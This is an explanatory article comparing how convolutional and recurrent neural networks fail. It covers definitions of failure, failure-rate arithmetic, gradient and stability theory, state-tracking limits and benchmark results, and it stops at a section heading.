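# Do Some Neural Network Architectures Fail Less Often? Convolutional and Recurrent Networks Compared

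## What convolutional and recurrent networks are, and what counts as failure

A neural network is a computer program that turns one set of numbers into another through layers of simple arithmetic. Each layer multiplies its inputs by weights, adds up the results and passes the sums through a fixed curve. A training algorithm starts from random weights and adjusts them over many examples until the network's outputs come close to the desired ones. People choose the network's architecture before training, which means deciding which computations it performs and how they connect.

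Convolutional networks (CNNs) and recurrent networks (RNNs) are two long-established families of neural networks. A CNN slides small filters across an image or a sequence. An RNN processes a sequence one step at a time and carries a memory from each step to the next. Transformers, the family behind most large language models, relate all parts of an input to one another directly.

Engineers who build neural networks into aircraft or heart monitors, and the regulators who approve those products, would like to know whether one kind of network fails less often than another. Answering that question requires a rough understanding of how each kind works and an exact definition of "failure", because researchers use the word for several different events.

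### How each architecture turns an input into an output

The basic part of a CNN is the filter, a short list of weights. For a sequence of readings x, a filter with k weights computes the output at step t as

yₜ = Σᵢ wᵢ xₜ₋ᵢ, with i running from 0 to k − 1.

A filter with the two weights 1 and −1 subtracts the previous reading from the current one, so its output is large wherever the signal jumps. The same weights apply at every position, so a filter that learns a pattern in one place also detects it elsewhere. For images, the filter is a small grid that moves in two directions. Later layers apply filters to the outputs of earlier ones, combining edges into shapes and shapes into objects. A final layer turns the result into a score for each possible answer. The design builds in the assumption that nearby values are related. Researchers call such an assumption an inductive bias.

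A simple RNN works through a sequence in order and updates a hidden state, a list of numbers that serves as its memory:

hₜ = f(W hₜ₋₁ + U xₜ).

Here xₜ is the input at step t, hₜ is the hidden state after that step, W and U are tables of weights, and f is a fixed function such as the hyperbolic tangent, which keeps every number between −1 and 1. A further layer converts the hidden state into an output, such as the probability that a heartbeat is abnormal. Bai, Kolter and Koltun (2018) point out in *An Empirical Evaluation of Generic Convolutional and Recurrent Networks for Sequence Modeling* that the network can discard the readings themselves, because the hidden state summarizes all of them so far.

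Simple RNNs are hard to train, in part because the signal that adjusts the weights tends to fade or explode over many steps. Two gated designs, the LSTM of 1997 and the GRU of 2014, ease the problem. An LSTM keeps a memory separate from its hidden state and updates it by a rule of the form new memory = (forget gate × old memory) + (input gate × new content). The gates are numbers between 0 and 1 that the network computes at each step, and a third gate controls how much of the memory appears in the hidden state. A GRU has no separate memory and uses a gate to set the proportions in which it blends the old hidden state with new content.

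Convolution can handle sequences too. In the temporal convolutional network (TCN) that Bai and colleagues describe, the output at each step depends only on that step and earlier ones. Each layer spaces its filter weights further apart than the layer below, usually doubling the gap. Three layers with filters of length 3 and gaps of 1, 2 and 4 cover the current step and the 14 before it, and each extra layer roughly doubles this window. A TCN can process all steps of a recorded sequence at once, whereas an RNN has to finish one step before it starts the next. In live use, however, the RNN has an advantage in memory, since it needs to store only its hidden state, while the TCN must store the raw readings for its whole window.

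A transformer uses attention. For each element of the input, such as a word, it computes three lists of numbers, called a query, a key and a value. It compares the element's query with the keys of the other elements, converts the matches into weights that add up to one, and uses those weights to output a weighted sum of the values. This lets any element draw directly on any other. However, Tan, Shen and colleagues (2026) explain in *The Evolution of Attention in Large Language Models* that the number of comparisons grows with the square of the input's length.

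Some networks belong to both families. State-space models, which are recent sequence models, update a hidden state at every step like an RNN, but without the curve f, so the recurrence can be multiplied out. The output at step t is then a weighted sum of all earlier inputs, in which each weight depends only on how long ago the input arrived. This is a convolution with a very long filter, so the same model can run as a convolution during training and as a recurrence in use. Newer versions such as Mamba can't run as a convolution, because the weights in their update depend on the input. Many practical systems also stack recurrent layers on top of convolutional ones, so they can't be classified as just a CNN or just an RNN.

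### Where convolutional and recurrent networks are still in use

Transformers have taken over much of the field, but both older families are still used, for example to analyze medical signals. *A Scoping Review of Deep Learning Methods for Photoplethysmography Data* (Nie, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) covers 460 papers from 2017 to 2025 on the optical pulse sensors found in smartwatches and bedside monitors. CNNs appear far more often in its table of representative studies than RNNs, CNN–RNN hybrids or transformers. In electrocardiography, *Advances in the Interpretation of the Electrocardiogram by Artificial Intelligence* describes CNNs as widely used to classify irregular rhythms and detect structural heart disease, because they pick up local features of the waveform. Another review, *Transformer models in cardiovascular medicine*, describes both older families as limited on long or complex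 recordings and suggests that attention could help there.

CNNs have little competition from other architectures on very small devices. MLPerf Tiny is a benchmark suite for networks that typically take up less than 100 kilobytes, according to MLCommons (2025), the consortium behind it. Of the five reference models in MLCommons' *Benchmark Suite Results*, four are convolutional and none is recurrent. The convolutional models cover image classification, person detection and the spotting of spoken keywords. Hardware reinforces this pattern. *TinyML Enhances CubeSat Mission Capabilities* (2026), a paper on small satellites, describes a microcontroller with a built-in accelerator designed specifically for CNNs.

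Recurrent networks remain in use where a system has to track a state that changes over time. *RiverFormer* (Ozer, Papp and colleagues, 2026) notes that operational river forecasting still relies mainly on them, and *AIFL* (2026) introduced another LSTM for daily forecasts worldwide. The National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025) lists self-driving cars and health care among the fields that apply RNNs and LSTMs to time series.

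Recurrence has also returned to language models in a new form. Tan and colleagues, who work at Alibaba, the maker of the Qwen models, compared eleven high-performing models with downloadable weights as of September 2026. Five of them contain recurrent layers: three Qwen3.8 models, Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3-Flash. In most of these five, three recurrent layers alternate with one attention layer. All eleven models use some attention.

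### Six events that go by the name of failure

A training run can fail to produce a usable network because the error stops falling too early or the weights grow without limit. This wastes time and money, but the failed network never reaches users. People who complain that RNNs are hard to train are describing this kind of failure, which is little evidence of how often a successfully trained RNN goes wrong.

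Whether a trained network's wrong prediction counts as a failure depends on the requirement. Pai (2025), in *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance*, describes a system that warns pilots when a taxiing aircraft approaches a "No Entry" sign. A CNN examines each camera image, and a further step confirms the sign once the CNN has detected it in enough of twelve images. If the CNN misses the sign in one image but detects it in the other eleven, it has made a wrong prediction, but the pilot still gets the warning.

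Predictions can also go wrong because the data have changed. The National Academies describe a drone that learned to race by trial and error and beat the Swiss champion by half a second. After a small change to the track, human champions easily outflew it. The drone's software worked as before, but its training had not prepared it for the new course.

Faulty hardware can corrupt a sound network. A particle strike may flip a bit in memory, turning a small weight into an enormous one until the wrong value is replaced. Such a temporary fault, which doesn't damage the chip, is called a soft error. Software bugs can also cause failures, and many are in the code around the network. If a program feeds the network images with the red and blue channels swapped, the network's predictions will suffer even if training went perfectly. The textbook chapter *Robust AI* separates hardware and software faults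 from weaknesses of the model itself, which makes sense because the remedies have little in common.

Finally, failure can mean harm in use. *Planning for Mistakes*, a chapter of another textbook, describes a driverless train whose vision model sometimes misses obstacles. A fenced track, doors along the platform edge and pressure sensors in the train doors can still prevent an accident. Hazards can also arise when every component works as designed, for instance because a sensor has limits that nobody foresaw, and *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) cites an automotive safety standard that deals with them. *Safety*, a companion chapter to *Planning for Mistakes*, warns that focusing narrowly on making mistakes rarer can distract engineers from limiting the damage when one occurs.

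One of these events can cause another. For example, a flipped bit can cause a wrong prediction, which can then cause an accident. But the number of events of one kind doesn't reliably indicate the number of another, so readers told that an architecture "fails less" need to know which of the six kinds the study counted.

### Reliability and robustness

Heim, Wright and Shriver (2025), in *A Guide to Failure in Machine Learning*, attribute the failures of trained models to a lack of either reliability or robustness. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology defines reliability as the ability to perform as required, without failure, for a given time and under given conditions, as quoted in CSET's *Why Improving AI Reliability Metrics May Not Lead to Reliability*. *Sustainability of Open-Source Machine Learning Robustness Assessment Tools* (2026) defines robustness as the capacity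 to keep predicting well under specified changes in the input. These changes may come from ordinary causes, such as fog or a worn sensor, or from an attacker.

A pedestrian detector trained on daylight images lacks reliability if it misses one pedestrian in a thousand in ordinary daylight, and lacks robustness to changes in light if it works well by day but poorly at dusk. The distinction matters when comparing architectures because one family could be more reliable but less robust than the other.

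The boundary depends on which conditions count as the "given conditions". If the specification includes dusk, misses at dusk count as reliability failures. Authors also define the terms differently, and *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* treats robustness as one component of reliability. CSET's practical warning that a model that does well on one reliability measure may do badly on others applies whichever definition is used.

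### Failure rate per input

To put a number on reliability, divide the inputs into kinds: clear day, rain, night and so on. Let pₖ be the share of inputs that belong to kind k, and qₖ the chance that the network fails on an input of that kind. The failure rate per input is then

F = Σₖ pₖ qₖ,

the sum, over all kinds, of how often each occurs times the chance of failing on it. Safety engineers call the list of shares pₖ the operational profile. It describes the world in which the network works, and only the qₖ describe the network.

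In Pai's version of the formula, every input is its own kind. A trained network that has stopped learning always gives the same answer to the same input, so each qₖ is either 0 or 1, and the only randomness is in which input comes next. That division is too fine for practical use. *Assessing the Reliability of Deep Learning Classifiers Through Robustness Evaluation* (2021) instead divides the input space into small cells and estimates both factors for each cell. If a cell contains examples with different correct answers, the method cautiously assumes that the network fails there.

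The profile can matter more than the network. *Planning for Mistakes* imagines an obstacle detector that is 99.99 percent accurate but never recognizes wheelchair users. If one image in 10,000 shows a wheelchair user and the detector gets everything else right, its failure rate is one in 10,000. At a station beside a hospital, where one image in 100 shows a wheelchair user, the same detector with the same weights would fail a hundred times as often.

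A change of profile can reverse the ranking of two networks. Suppose network A fails on 1 percent of daytime images and 10 percent of night images, and network B fails on 2 percent and 4 percent. If 95 percent of the images are taken by day, A fails on 1.45 percent overall and B on 2.1 percent. If half are taken by day and half at night, A fails on 5.5 percent and B on 3 percent.

*Planning for Mistakes* calls it dangerous to reason about a model's mistakes as if they were random, because they cluster on particular inputs and groups, and future mistakes may not resemble current ones. The separate qₖ in the formula account for the clustering, but not for a profile that changes unnoticed. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (2026) explicitly assumes a stable operational profile and treats each call to a classifier as one demand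 from it. It also separates false alarms from misses before adding up their probabilities, which is sensible for an obstacle detector because a false alarm delays the train, while a miss may kill someone.

### Failures per hour

Aircraft safety targets are usually given in failures per hour of operation, and engineers measure computer chip failure rates in FIT, or failures per billion hours. Multiplying failures per input by inputs per hour gives failures per hour. For example, a detector that processes ten images a second handles 36,000 an hour. If it fails on one image in a million, it fails 0.036 times per hour, or about once every 28 hours.

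This simple multiplication treats every wrong image as a separate failure, which is rarely right. In Pai's example, the safety assessment allows at most one lost warning per thousand flight hours. A breakdown of the possible causes allots 4 × 10⁻⁴ per flight to signs that the CNN component misses. Pai assumes two signs in an average four-hour flight and so halves this figure to 2 × 10⁻⁴ per sign.

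How accurate the CNN must be on a single image to meet this target depends on whether its misses are independent. Suppose it misses the sign in one image in ten, and the system needs six detections out of twelve. If the misses are independent, the system will overlook about five signs in 100,000, comfortably within the target. But successive images of the same sign look much alike. If the glare that hides the sign in one image hides it in all twelve, the system will overlook one sign in ten, about 2,000 times as many, even though the error rate per image is the same.

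Civil aviation has so far applied numerical failure targets only to hardware. For software, it prescribes a development process whose rigor varies. Neural networks fit neither approach well, and Pai expects regulators to demand numerical targets for them too.

### Why a family has no failure rate of its own

"CNN" and "RNN" name plans, and a plan makes no predictions. The chances qₖ exist only for a particular trained network, and the shares pₖ only for a particular use. So there is no such thing as the failure rate of CNNs. There are failure rates of individual CNNs, and the most a study can show about the family is that, with everything else held equal, swapping the architecture changes the rate. "Everything else" covers a good deal:

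- The task and the requirement, including which errors count as failures.
- The training data, how much of it there is, and how the researchers separated it from the test data.
- The inputs the network receives and the processing they undergo first. In a study of speech commands on microcontrollers, *End-to-End Efficiency in Keyword Spotting* (2025), the preparation of the audio mattered for performance in practice alongside the accuracy of the network.
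- The size of the network.
- The training recipe: the quantity being minimized, the length of training, any earlier training on other data, the effort spent on tuning, and the luck of the random starting weights.
- The score used to compare the results.
- The hardware and the precision of its arithmetic.

The separation of training and test data is easy to overlook. *Transformer models in cardiovascular medicine* reports accuracies above 99 percent for a transformer that locates and classifies heartbeats, but cautions that the model was not independently validated on separate patients. If heartbeats from one person appear in both the training and the test data, a network can score well by recognizing the person.

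River forecasting shows how much these confounds can matter. Ozer and colleagues compared their transformer, RiverFormer, with the LSTM from Google's flood forecasting model. They retrained the LSTM three times from different random starts, using the same river gauges, inputs, data split and training budget as for RiverFormer. On the Kling–Gupta efficiency, where 1 is a perfect forecast, RiverFormer scored 0.69 and the retrained LSTM 0.65. Google's published forecasts scored 0.68. They came from an LSTM trained on 5,680 gauges instead of 3,616, with snowfall data as an additional input, so most of the apparent gap between the architectures disappears when the LSTM gets better data.

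The results also change with the score used. On the Nash–Sutcliffe efficiency, which also has a maximum of 1, the transformer scored 0.59, the retrained LSTM 0.54 and the published one just under 0.56, so most of the gap remains. For floods of a size that recurs every five or ten years, a third model, RiverMamba, did better than both. RiverMamba is a state-space model whose training gives extra weight to extreme events, and it receives river flow estimates that the others do not. We can't tell from this comparison whether its lead comes from the architecture, the training or the additional input. None of these scores is a failure rate, which would require first deciding how wrong a flood forecast may be before it counts as failed.

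## What theory predicts about how each family fails

Some weaknesses come from an architecture's design and are present before training. Researchers can use mathematics to identify the inputs that expose these weaknesses, but not to determine how often those inputs occur in use.

### Gradients that vanish or explode

To train a network, an algorithm computes how much the error would change if each weight changed slightly. These sensitivities make up the gradient, and the algorithm moves the weights in the direction that reduces the error. An RNN uses the same weights at every step, so a weight's effect on the error at step t is a sum of contributions from all the steps up to t. The contribution from step k depends on how strongly the hidden state at step t responds to the hidden state at step k. By the chain rule of calculus, this response is a product:

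∂hₜ/∂hₖ = Jₜ Jₜ₋₁ … Jₖ₊₁, where Jᵢ = Dᵢ W.

Each J is a Jacobian, a table of how much each number in one hidden state changes when a number in the previous hidden state changes. W is the table of recurrent weights from the RNN's update rule, and Dᵢ contains the slopes of the curve f at step i.

If the hidden state is a single number and f is a straight line with slope 1, the product is wᵗ⁻ᵏ. Over 100 steps, a weight of 0.9 gives about 0.00003, and a weight of 1.1 gives about 14,000. With the smaller weight, the network learns almost nothing from an event 100 steps back. With the larger one, distant steps dominate the gradient, and a single update can move the weights far from good values.

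Yoshua Bengio and colleagues analyzed the case of a single hidden unit in 1994. *On the difficulty of training Recurrent Neural Networks* (Pascanu, Mikolov and Bengio, 2012) extended the argument to hidden states of any size. A Jacobian can stretch a list of numbers by at most the steepest slope of f times W's largest singular value, which is the most that W can stretch a list. The hyperbolic tangent has a slope of at most 1, so with that f, if W's largest singular value is below 1, the product of Jacobians shrinks exponentially and the gradient must vanish. The paper states this condition using W's largest eigenvalue, which is correct for a network without the curve f, but the proof for curved f needs the singular value, which can be larger. The gradient can explode only if the largest singular value is above 1, and even then it might not, because the flat parts of f may cancel the stretching.

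Exploding gradients are easy to detect and treat. When the gradient's length exceeds a threshold, clipping scales it back to that threshold. Vanishing gradients are harder to deal with. The lecture notes *Natural Language Understanding with Distributed Representation* (2015) explain that a gradient near zero may mean either that the early event has no bearing on the answer or that the current weights fail to carry the information forward. Training can therefore produce an RNN that ignores early evidence, without any warning.

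The LSTM eases the problem by carrying information more directly through a separate memory. Along this route, the product of Jacobians becomes a product of forget-gate values, without W or the slopes of f. Over 100 steps, a gate that stays at 0.999 preserves 90 percent of the signal, one at 0.99 preserves 37 percent, and one at 0.9 preserves only 0.003 percent. Training can therefore adjust how quickly the signal fades, but any gate value below 1 still makes it fade. The gates also depend on the previous hidden state through other weight matrices, and gradients can still explode along those routes. Bai and colleagues tuned both the clipping threshold and the forget gate's starting value when they trained recurrent networks for their comparison with TCNs.

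Gradients can also vanish or explode in CNNs, because backpropagation through a chain of layers produces a product of Jacobians. The textbook *Machine Learning* (2025) describes both problems as common to all types of deep network. But in a temporal convolutional network (TCN), the length of the product depends on the number of layers, and 16 convolutional layers are enough to cover about a thousand time steps. An RNN needs a product of about a thousand Jacobians to cover the same number of steps.

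### How far back each network can reach

The reach of a TCN follows from its design. A convolution with k weights spaced d steps apart looks back (k − 1)d steps. In the version that Bai and colleagues tested, each block contains two convolutions with the same spacing, and the spacing doubles from block to block: 1, 2, 4 and so on. Over L blocks these spacings add up to 2ᴸ − 1, so the output depends on

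R = 1 + 2(k − 1)(2ᴸ − 1)

steps, including the current one. With filters of length 3 and eight blocks, R is 1 + 4 × 255, or 1,021.

Nothing before this window can affect the output. In a heart monitor that takes 250 readings a second, 1,021 steps cover just over four seconds. If the correct diagnosis depends on a beat five seconds ago, no amount of training data will help. Adding a ninth block would, because it extends the window to 2,045 steps. Bai and colleagues warn that a TCN may perform poorly when engineers move it from a task that needs little memory to one that needs much more.

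An RNN has no such cutoff. The influence of an old input fades gradually, at a rate that depends on the trained weights and later inputs. Engineers can calculate a TCN's window in advance and compare it with what the task requires, but they have to measure how long a particular RNN retains information. RNNs' theoretically unlimited memory may also be of little use. In a copying test covered in the next section, LSTMs and GRUs lost information much sooner than TCNs of the same size.

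The cutoff also helps by limiting how long a bad input affects the output. If a sensor glitch corrupts one reading, the output of the TCN above no longer depends on that reading 1,021 steps later. In an RNN, the glitch can affect the hidden state indefinitely, and its effect can grow.

### Instability on long sequences

The product of Jacobians describes how an RNN behaves after training as well as how it learns. A small error in the hidden state at step k changes the state at step t by roughly that product times the error, so the error grows if the product grows with time.

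Tanay, Sootla and colleagues (2020), in *Diagnosing and Preventing Instabilities in Recurrent Video Processing*, observed this in networks that remove noise from video. These networks belong to both families because convolutional layers process each frame and feedback connections carry information to the next. The researchers retrained a published model on clips of seven frames and ran it on four videos of 1,600 frames, a little over a minute each. The picture collapsed in all four videos after 200 to 1,500 frames and never recovered. Colored blotches appeared at random places and spread until they covered the whole frame.

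They then trained six models, combining two convolutional designs with three kinds of feedback, and ran each on about two and a half hours of video. Three of the six collapsed, the most fragile usually within 29 to 75 frames. In another, a tenth of the collapses came after more than 5,709 frames, or about four minutes, so the model could easily have passed a short test. Both models that fed back only their output image remained stable, which suggests that the kind of feedback matters as well as whether there is any.

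A mathematical condition rules out such collapses. Let φ be the rule that updates the hidden state, and let h and h′ be any two hidden states that receive the same input x. The network is stable if

‖φ(h, x) − φ(h′, x)‖ ≤ L ‖h − h′‖, with L below 1.

The bars measure the distance between two states. Each step multiplies that distance by at most L (L here is unrelated to the number of blocks in a TCN). With L = 0.9, less than 1 percent of an error remains after 44 steps.

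L is impractical to compute exactly for large networks, but it cannot exceed the product of the layers' largest singular values, so keeping each of those values below 1 guarantees stability. Tanay and colleagues held each value at exactly 1, the boundary of the guaranteed range, in their most fragile model. This stopped the collapses but lowered picture quality from 35.74 to 35.31 decibels. A looser constraint without a guarantee also stopped the collapses and lowered quality less, to 35.59 decibels.

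The guarantee also limits memory. If L is below 1, a change in the state at step k is multiplied by at most Lᵗ⁻ᵏ by step t, which is the condition for vanishing gradients. An RNN with this guarantee therefore loses old information exponentially fast, and Tanay and colleagues found that tighter constraints shortened the stretch of video that influenced the output.

Training on longer clips may not be enough. A small model trained on 56 frames at a time still became unstable in use, and its gradients exploded during training. A TCN has no internal feedback, so errors can't circulate inside it. The risk returns if a program feeds the TCN's predictions back to it as inputs, as forecasting systems often do.

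### Inputs longer than those in training

Even a stable network may not have learned a rule that works on sequences longer than its training examples. Delétang, Ruoss and colleagues (2022), in *Neural Networks and the Chomsky Hierarchy*, trained networks on strings of up to 40 symbols and tested them on strings of 41 to 500. They arranged 15 tasks by the kind of memory a conventional program would need to solve them. The simplest tasks, called regular, need only a fixed number of states. For example, to decide whether a string contains an even number of b's (the parity task), a program only has to track whether the count so far is even or odd. Reversing a string is harder, because the program has to store all of it.

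The table gives the percentage of correct outputs on the longer strings for seven of the tasks. The first four are regular.

| Task | Chance | RNN | LSTM | Transformer | CNN |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compare first and last symbol | 50 | 100 | 100 | 96.4 | 50.1 |
| Arithmetic modulo 5 | 20 | 100 | 100 | 24.2 | 20.1 |
| Parity | 50 | 100 | 100 | 52.0 | 50.0 |
| Position on a ring of five | 20 | 100 | 100 | 61.9 | 20.1 |
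| Reverse a string | 50 | 62.0 | 60.9 | 62.3 | 53.0 |
| Repeat a string twice | 50 | 50.3 | 57.6 | 52.8 | 50.0 |
| Sort symbols | 20 | 27.9 | 99.3 | 91.9 | 29.1 |

Recurrent networks solved every regular task, and the CNN did no better than chance on any of them. The CNN's limited window is a likely reason, since five layers with filters of at most 11 steps span no more than 51 steps. Delétang and colleagues point out that other researchers got near-perfect results on a similar task with a convolutional network that adds layers as the input gets longer. The CNN therefore seems to have failed because its depth was fixed, not necessarily because it used convolution.

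The transformer's failure on the ring task has a different cause. The task requires counting forward and backward moves, but the attention layers computed each kind's share of the moves instead. As the strings got longer, the shares that correspond to different answers got closer together, until the later layers could no longer distinguish them.

Recurrence didn't help with tasks that require storing the whole input. The plain RNN and the LSTM both failed to reverse or repeat long strings. An RNN with an added stack, a memory that returns the most recent item first, reversed them perfectly.

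These scores are the best of ten random starts, because the researchers wanted to know whether an architecture could learn the rule at all. On parity, the plain RNN averaged 95.5 percent over the ten starts, with a standard deviation of 14.2 points. An RNN trained only once may therefore score much lower than the table shows.

### Keeping track of a state

Like state-space models, many other newer recurrent layers omit the curve f. Their update is affine, meaning it has the form new state = A × old state + b, where A and b may depend on the current input but not on the old state.

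Chung, Choi and Kim (2026), in *Rethinking State Tracking in Recurrent Models Through Error Control Dynamics*, proved that an exact affine network can't correct the errors that matter most. The core of the proof is short. Suppose that the hidden state c₁ stands for "even" and c₂ for "odd". Some inputs, such as two b's in a row, leave the answer unchanged, so they must return each of these states to itself:

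A c₁ + b = c₁ and A c₂ + b = c₂.

Here A and b describe the combined effect of the two inputs. Subtracting one equation from the other gives A(c₁ − c₂) = c₁ − c₂, so A leaves the direction from one state to the other unchanged. An error that pushes the hidden state from "even" toward "odd" therefore keeps its full size, and later errors add to it.

A network with a curve such as the hyperbolic tangent can shrink small errors around both c₁ and c₂ while keeping the two states apart, because the slope of the curve depends on the current state. This can partly resolve the conflict between stability and memory. If L is below 1, every pair of hidden states moves closer together, whereas a network that shrinks errors only around a few separate states can stay near one of them for a long time.

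Chung and colleagues trained networks on sequences of up to 60 steps, then recorded the longest test sequence, up to 1,000 steps, on which accuracy was still at least 90 percent. On a task that tracks the order of three shuffled objects, a one-layer RNN with the hyperbolic tangent reached 1,000 steps. A two-layer Gated DeltaNet, a kind of recurrent layer found in the Qwen 3.5 language models, reached 200. Mamba, a state-space model, failed to learn the task even at training length. One two-layer affine network also reached 1,000, so the theorem doesn't determine when a real, approximate network will break down. The researchers could predict the point of breakdown fairly well by measuring when hidden states for the same answer had spread to half the distance between neighboring answers. They stress that affine networks needn't fail at the lengths they were trained on.

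Affine recurrent networks can't represent parity if their matrix A has only positive eigenvalues (the factors by which A scales certain directions). Grazzi and colleagues proved this, and *Provably Shorter Scratchpads in Hybrid DeltaNet-Attention Decoders* (2026) summarizes the proof. When the hidden state is a single number, each b must flip it, which multiplying by −1 does but multiplying by a positive number can't. Mamba and Gated DeltaNet typically have positive eigenvalues, according to *M²RNN* (2026). Extra layers can partly compensate. In *On the Role of Depth in the Expressivity of RNNs* (2026), networks with curves only between layers failed to learn parity on 20-step sequences when they had one or two layers, but came close to solving it with four or eight. When the curve was inside the recurrence, one layer and fewer than 20 hidden units were enough.

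Merrill, Li and colleagues (2026) explain in *Olmo Hybrid* that transformers and RNNs have complementary limits. Under a standard conjecture in complexity theory, a transformer with a fixed number of layers can't track the hardest kinds of state over arbitrarily long inputs. An RNN can, but it struggles to recall items from a long list. A hidden state that stores n bits can take at most 2ⁿ values, so if the list contains more than n bits, two different lists must produce the same hidden state. The network will then answer some question about one of them wrongly. A hybrid with attention and recurrent layers can do both tasks, and did so in small experiments.

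To see whether this matters in practice, Merrill and colleagues trained a hybrid language model with 7 billion weights that closely matched an existing transformer. On a test of long inputs, the hybrid scored 76.9 and the transformer 70.9. On code, which supplied the examples for their theory, the scores after the second stage of training were closer, at 32.9 and 32.1. So a proof that one architecture can solve a problem that another can't is a poor guide to how much their scores will differ on ordinary benchmarks.

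### Why small shifts can change a CNN's output

If an image moves by one pixel, the output of a convolution moves by one pixel too. Most image CNNs, however, also shrink the image between layers, for example by keeping only every second value. Suppose a layer produces the values 0, 1, 0, 1, 0, 1, 0, 1. Keeping the first, third, fifth and seventh gives 0, 0, 0, 0. If the image moves by one pixel, the values become 1, 0, 1, 0, 1, 0, 1, 0, and the same rule gives 1, 1, 1, 1, so the next layer receives opposite inputs from two images that a person could hardly tell apart.

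Signal engineers call this aliasing. The sampling theorem requires more than two samples per repetition to capture a pattern, and here there is only one. A network that halves the image five times is guaranteed to preserve shifts only if they are multiples of 32 pixels.

Azulay and Weiss (2018), in *Why do deep convolutional networks generalize so poorly to small image transformations?*, found that small shifts can drastically change a CNN's prediction, and they traced the problem to designs that ignore the sampling theorem. *Parameter-Efficient Architectural Modifications for Translation-Invariant CNNs* (2026) reports that accuracy peaks when the shift lines up with the spacing of the retained values and dips in between, as this explanation predicts. Azulay and Weiss also found that adding shifted copies of images to the training data teaches CNNs to ignore shifts only in images that closely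 resemble typical training images.

*Accurate Shift Invariant Convolutional Neural Networks Using Gaussian-Hermite Moments* (2026) describes Zhang's 2019 remedy, which is to blur the values before discarding any. In the example above, averaging each value with its neighbor gives 0.5 everywhere, so both versions of the image produce the same result. But the blur also erases the pattern, which is a loss if the pattern was useful.

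Another method keeps whichever possible set of values has the most energy, so the choice moves with the image. *Alias-Free ViT* (2025) notes that this gives perfect consistency for cyclic shifts by whole pixels, in which the pixels that leave one edge reappear at the opposite edge. When a real camera moves, new scenery enters the picture, so this guarantee does not apply, and *Lost in Translation* (2024) reports that modern networks still have trouble with small, realistic changes. Switching to a transformer does not solve the problem either, since *Alias-Free ViT* describes vision transformers as even more sensitive to shifts than CNNs.

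### The no-free-lunch theorem

Each family has weaknesses on some tasks. A theorem that David Wolpert published in 1996 is often cited as proof that no design could avoid all such weaknesses. It states that all learning methods have the same accuracy on inputs outside the training data when averaged over every possible task with equal weight.

Suppose, for example, that there are only eight possible inputs, each with the correct answer "yes" or "no", and that the training data contain six of them. The other two inputs have four possible combinations of answers, all consistent with the training data. Whatever a network predicts for one of these inputs, it will be right in two of the four cases. Every architecture's accuracy on the two inputs therefore averages 50 percent over the four cases, the same as random guessing. If CNNs beat RNNs on some tasks, RNNs must beat CNNs by the same total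 amount on others, so no family can be the best on every possible task.

To do better than chance, a network needs assumptions that don't come from the data. Delétang and colleagues give the example of the sequence 2, 4, 6, 8, which has infinitely many possible continuations. People choose 10 because they expect a simple rule. A CNN's assumption that neighboring pixels are related helps with photographs but would be useless if someone scrambled the pixels of every image in the same random way.

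In 2023, Micah Goldblum and colleagues replied that real tasks are not drawn evenly from all possible ones. They measured the complexity of a dataset by the length of the shortest program that can generate it. By this measure, almost all of the tasks in Wolpert's average are random noise. Fewer than one in a thousand long strings of zeros and ones can be shortened by more than ten bits, because there are too few short programs. Real data have far more structure, and they argued that neural networks of different designs are all biased toward simple patterns. They showed, for instance, that networks designed for images could also compress data from unrelated fields.

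Merrill and colleagues use a similar idea when they recommend making architectures as flexible as efficient training allows and relying on training to find a simple solution. If this is right, one family could be more accurate than another on most of the tasks engineers care about, with the offsetting losses falling on tasks that nobody will ever set. Wolpert's theorem allows this, so only experiments can settle the question.

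## Comparisons on the same tasks

Researchers have often trained CNNs and RNNs on the same data and compared their scores. These experiments directly test which network makes fewer mistakes, but a fair comparison is hard to set up because a network's score also depends on how much effort went into training it.

### Eleven sequence tasks

In 2018, Bai and colleagues ran the main head-to-head comparison, testing their TCN against a simple RNN, an LSTM and a GRU. They used eleven tests that researchers had long used to compare recurrent networks with each other, which should, if anything, have favored the recurrent networks. In most of the tests, the networks had about the same number of weights. The team tuned the recurrent networks with a grid search, which tries many combinations of settings such as the learning rate (how far each update moves the weights). They tuned the TCN very little,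 mainly adjusting its depth and filter length so that its window covered as much of the past as the task required.

| Test | Measure | Simple RNN | LSTM | GRU | TCN |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sequential MNIST | accuracy, % | 21.5 | 87.2 | 96.2 | 99.0 |
| Permuted MNIST | accuracy, % | 25.3 | 85.7 | 87.3 | 97.2 |
| Adding problem, 600 steps | loss | 0.177 | 0.164 | 0.00005 | 0.00006 |
| Copy memory, 1,000 steps | loss | 0.0202 | 0.0204 | 0.0197 | 0.00004 |
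| Bach chorales | loss | 8.91 | 8.45 | 8.43 | 8.10 |
| Folk tunes | loss | 4.05 | 3.29 | 3.46 | 3.07 |
| Penn Treebank, words | perplexity | 114.50 | 78.93 | 92.48 | 88.68 |
| Wikitext-103, words | perplexity | – | 48.4 | – | 45.19 |
| LAMBADA, words | perplexity | 14,725 | 4,186 | – | 1,279 |
| Penn Treebank, characters | bits per character | 1.48 | 1.36 | 1.37 | 1.31 |
| text8, characters | bits per character | 1.69 | 1.50 | 1.53 | 1.45 |

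Higher is better for accuracy, and lower is better for everything else. In sequential MNIST, the network reads the 784 pixels of a handwritten digit one at a time and then identifies the digit. Permuted MNIST is the same task, but with the pixels of every image shuffled into the same random order. In the adding problem, the network reads 600 random numbers, two of them marked, and outputs the sum of those two. In the language tests, the network predicts the next word or character. A perplexity of 79 means that the network's predictions are, on average, as uncertain as a choice among 79 equally likely words.

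The TCN scored best on nine of the eleven tests and nearly tied with the GRU on the adding problem. The LSTM scored best on the word-level test using the Penn Treebank, a small collection of text.

The three recurrent networks often differed more from each other than the best of them did from the TCN. Out of every 100 digits in sequential MNIST, the TCN got 1 wrong, the GRU about 4, the LSTM about 13 and the simple RNN 78 or 79. On the adding problem, a program that always answers 1 has a loss of about 0.177. The simple RNN did no better than that and the LSTM hardly any better, while the GRU solved the problem almost perfectly. An engineer therefore can't predict how well a network will do on these tasks from knowing only that it is recurrent.

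The study compared plain versions of each design. According to the paper's supplement, more specialized models built on recurrent networks had already beaten the TCN on all seven music and language tests. On the word-level Penn Treebank test, the best of them had a perplexity of 47.7, although it was larger. The LSTM scores for Wikitext-103 and LAMBADA come from another team's paper, so those two comparisons are less controlled than the rest. The table gives one score for each network and does not show how much that score would vary between training runs.

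### Two memory tests with opposite results

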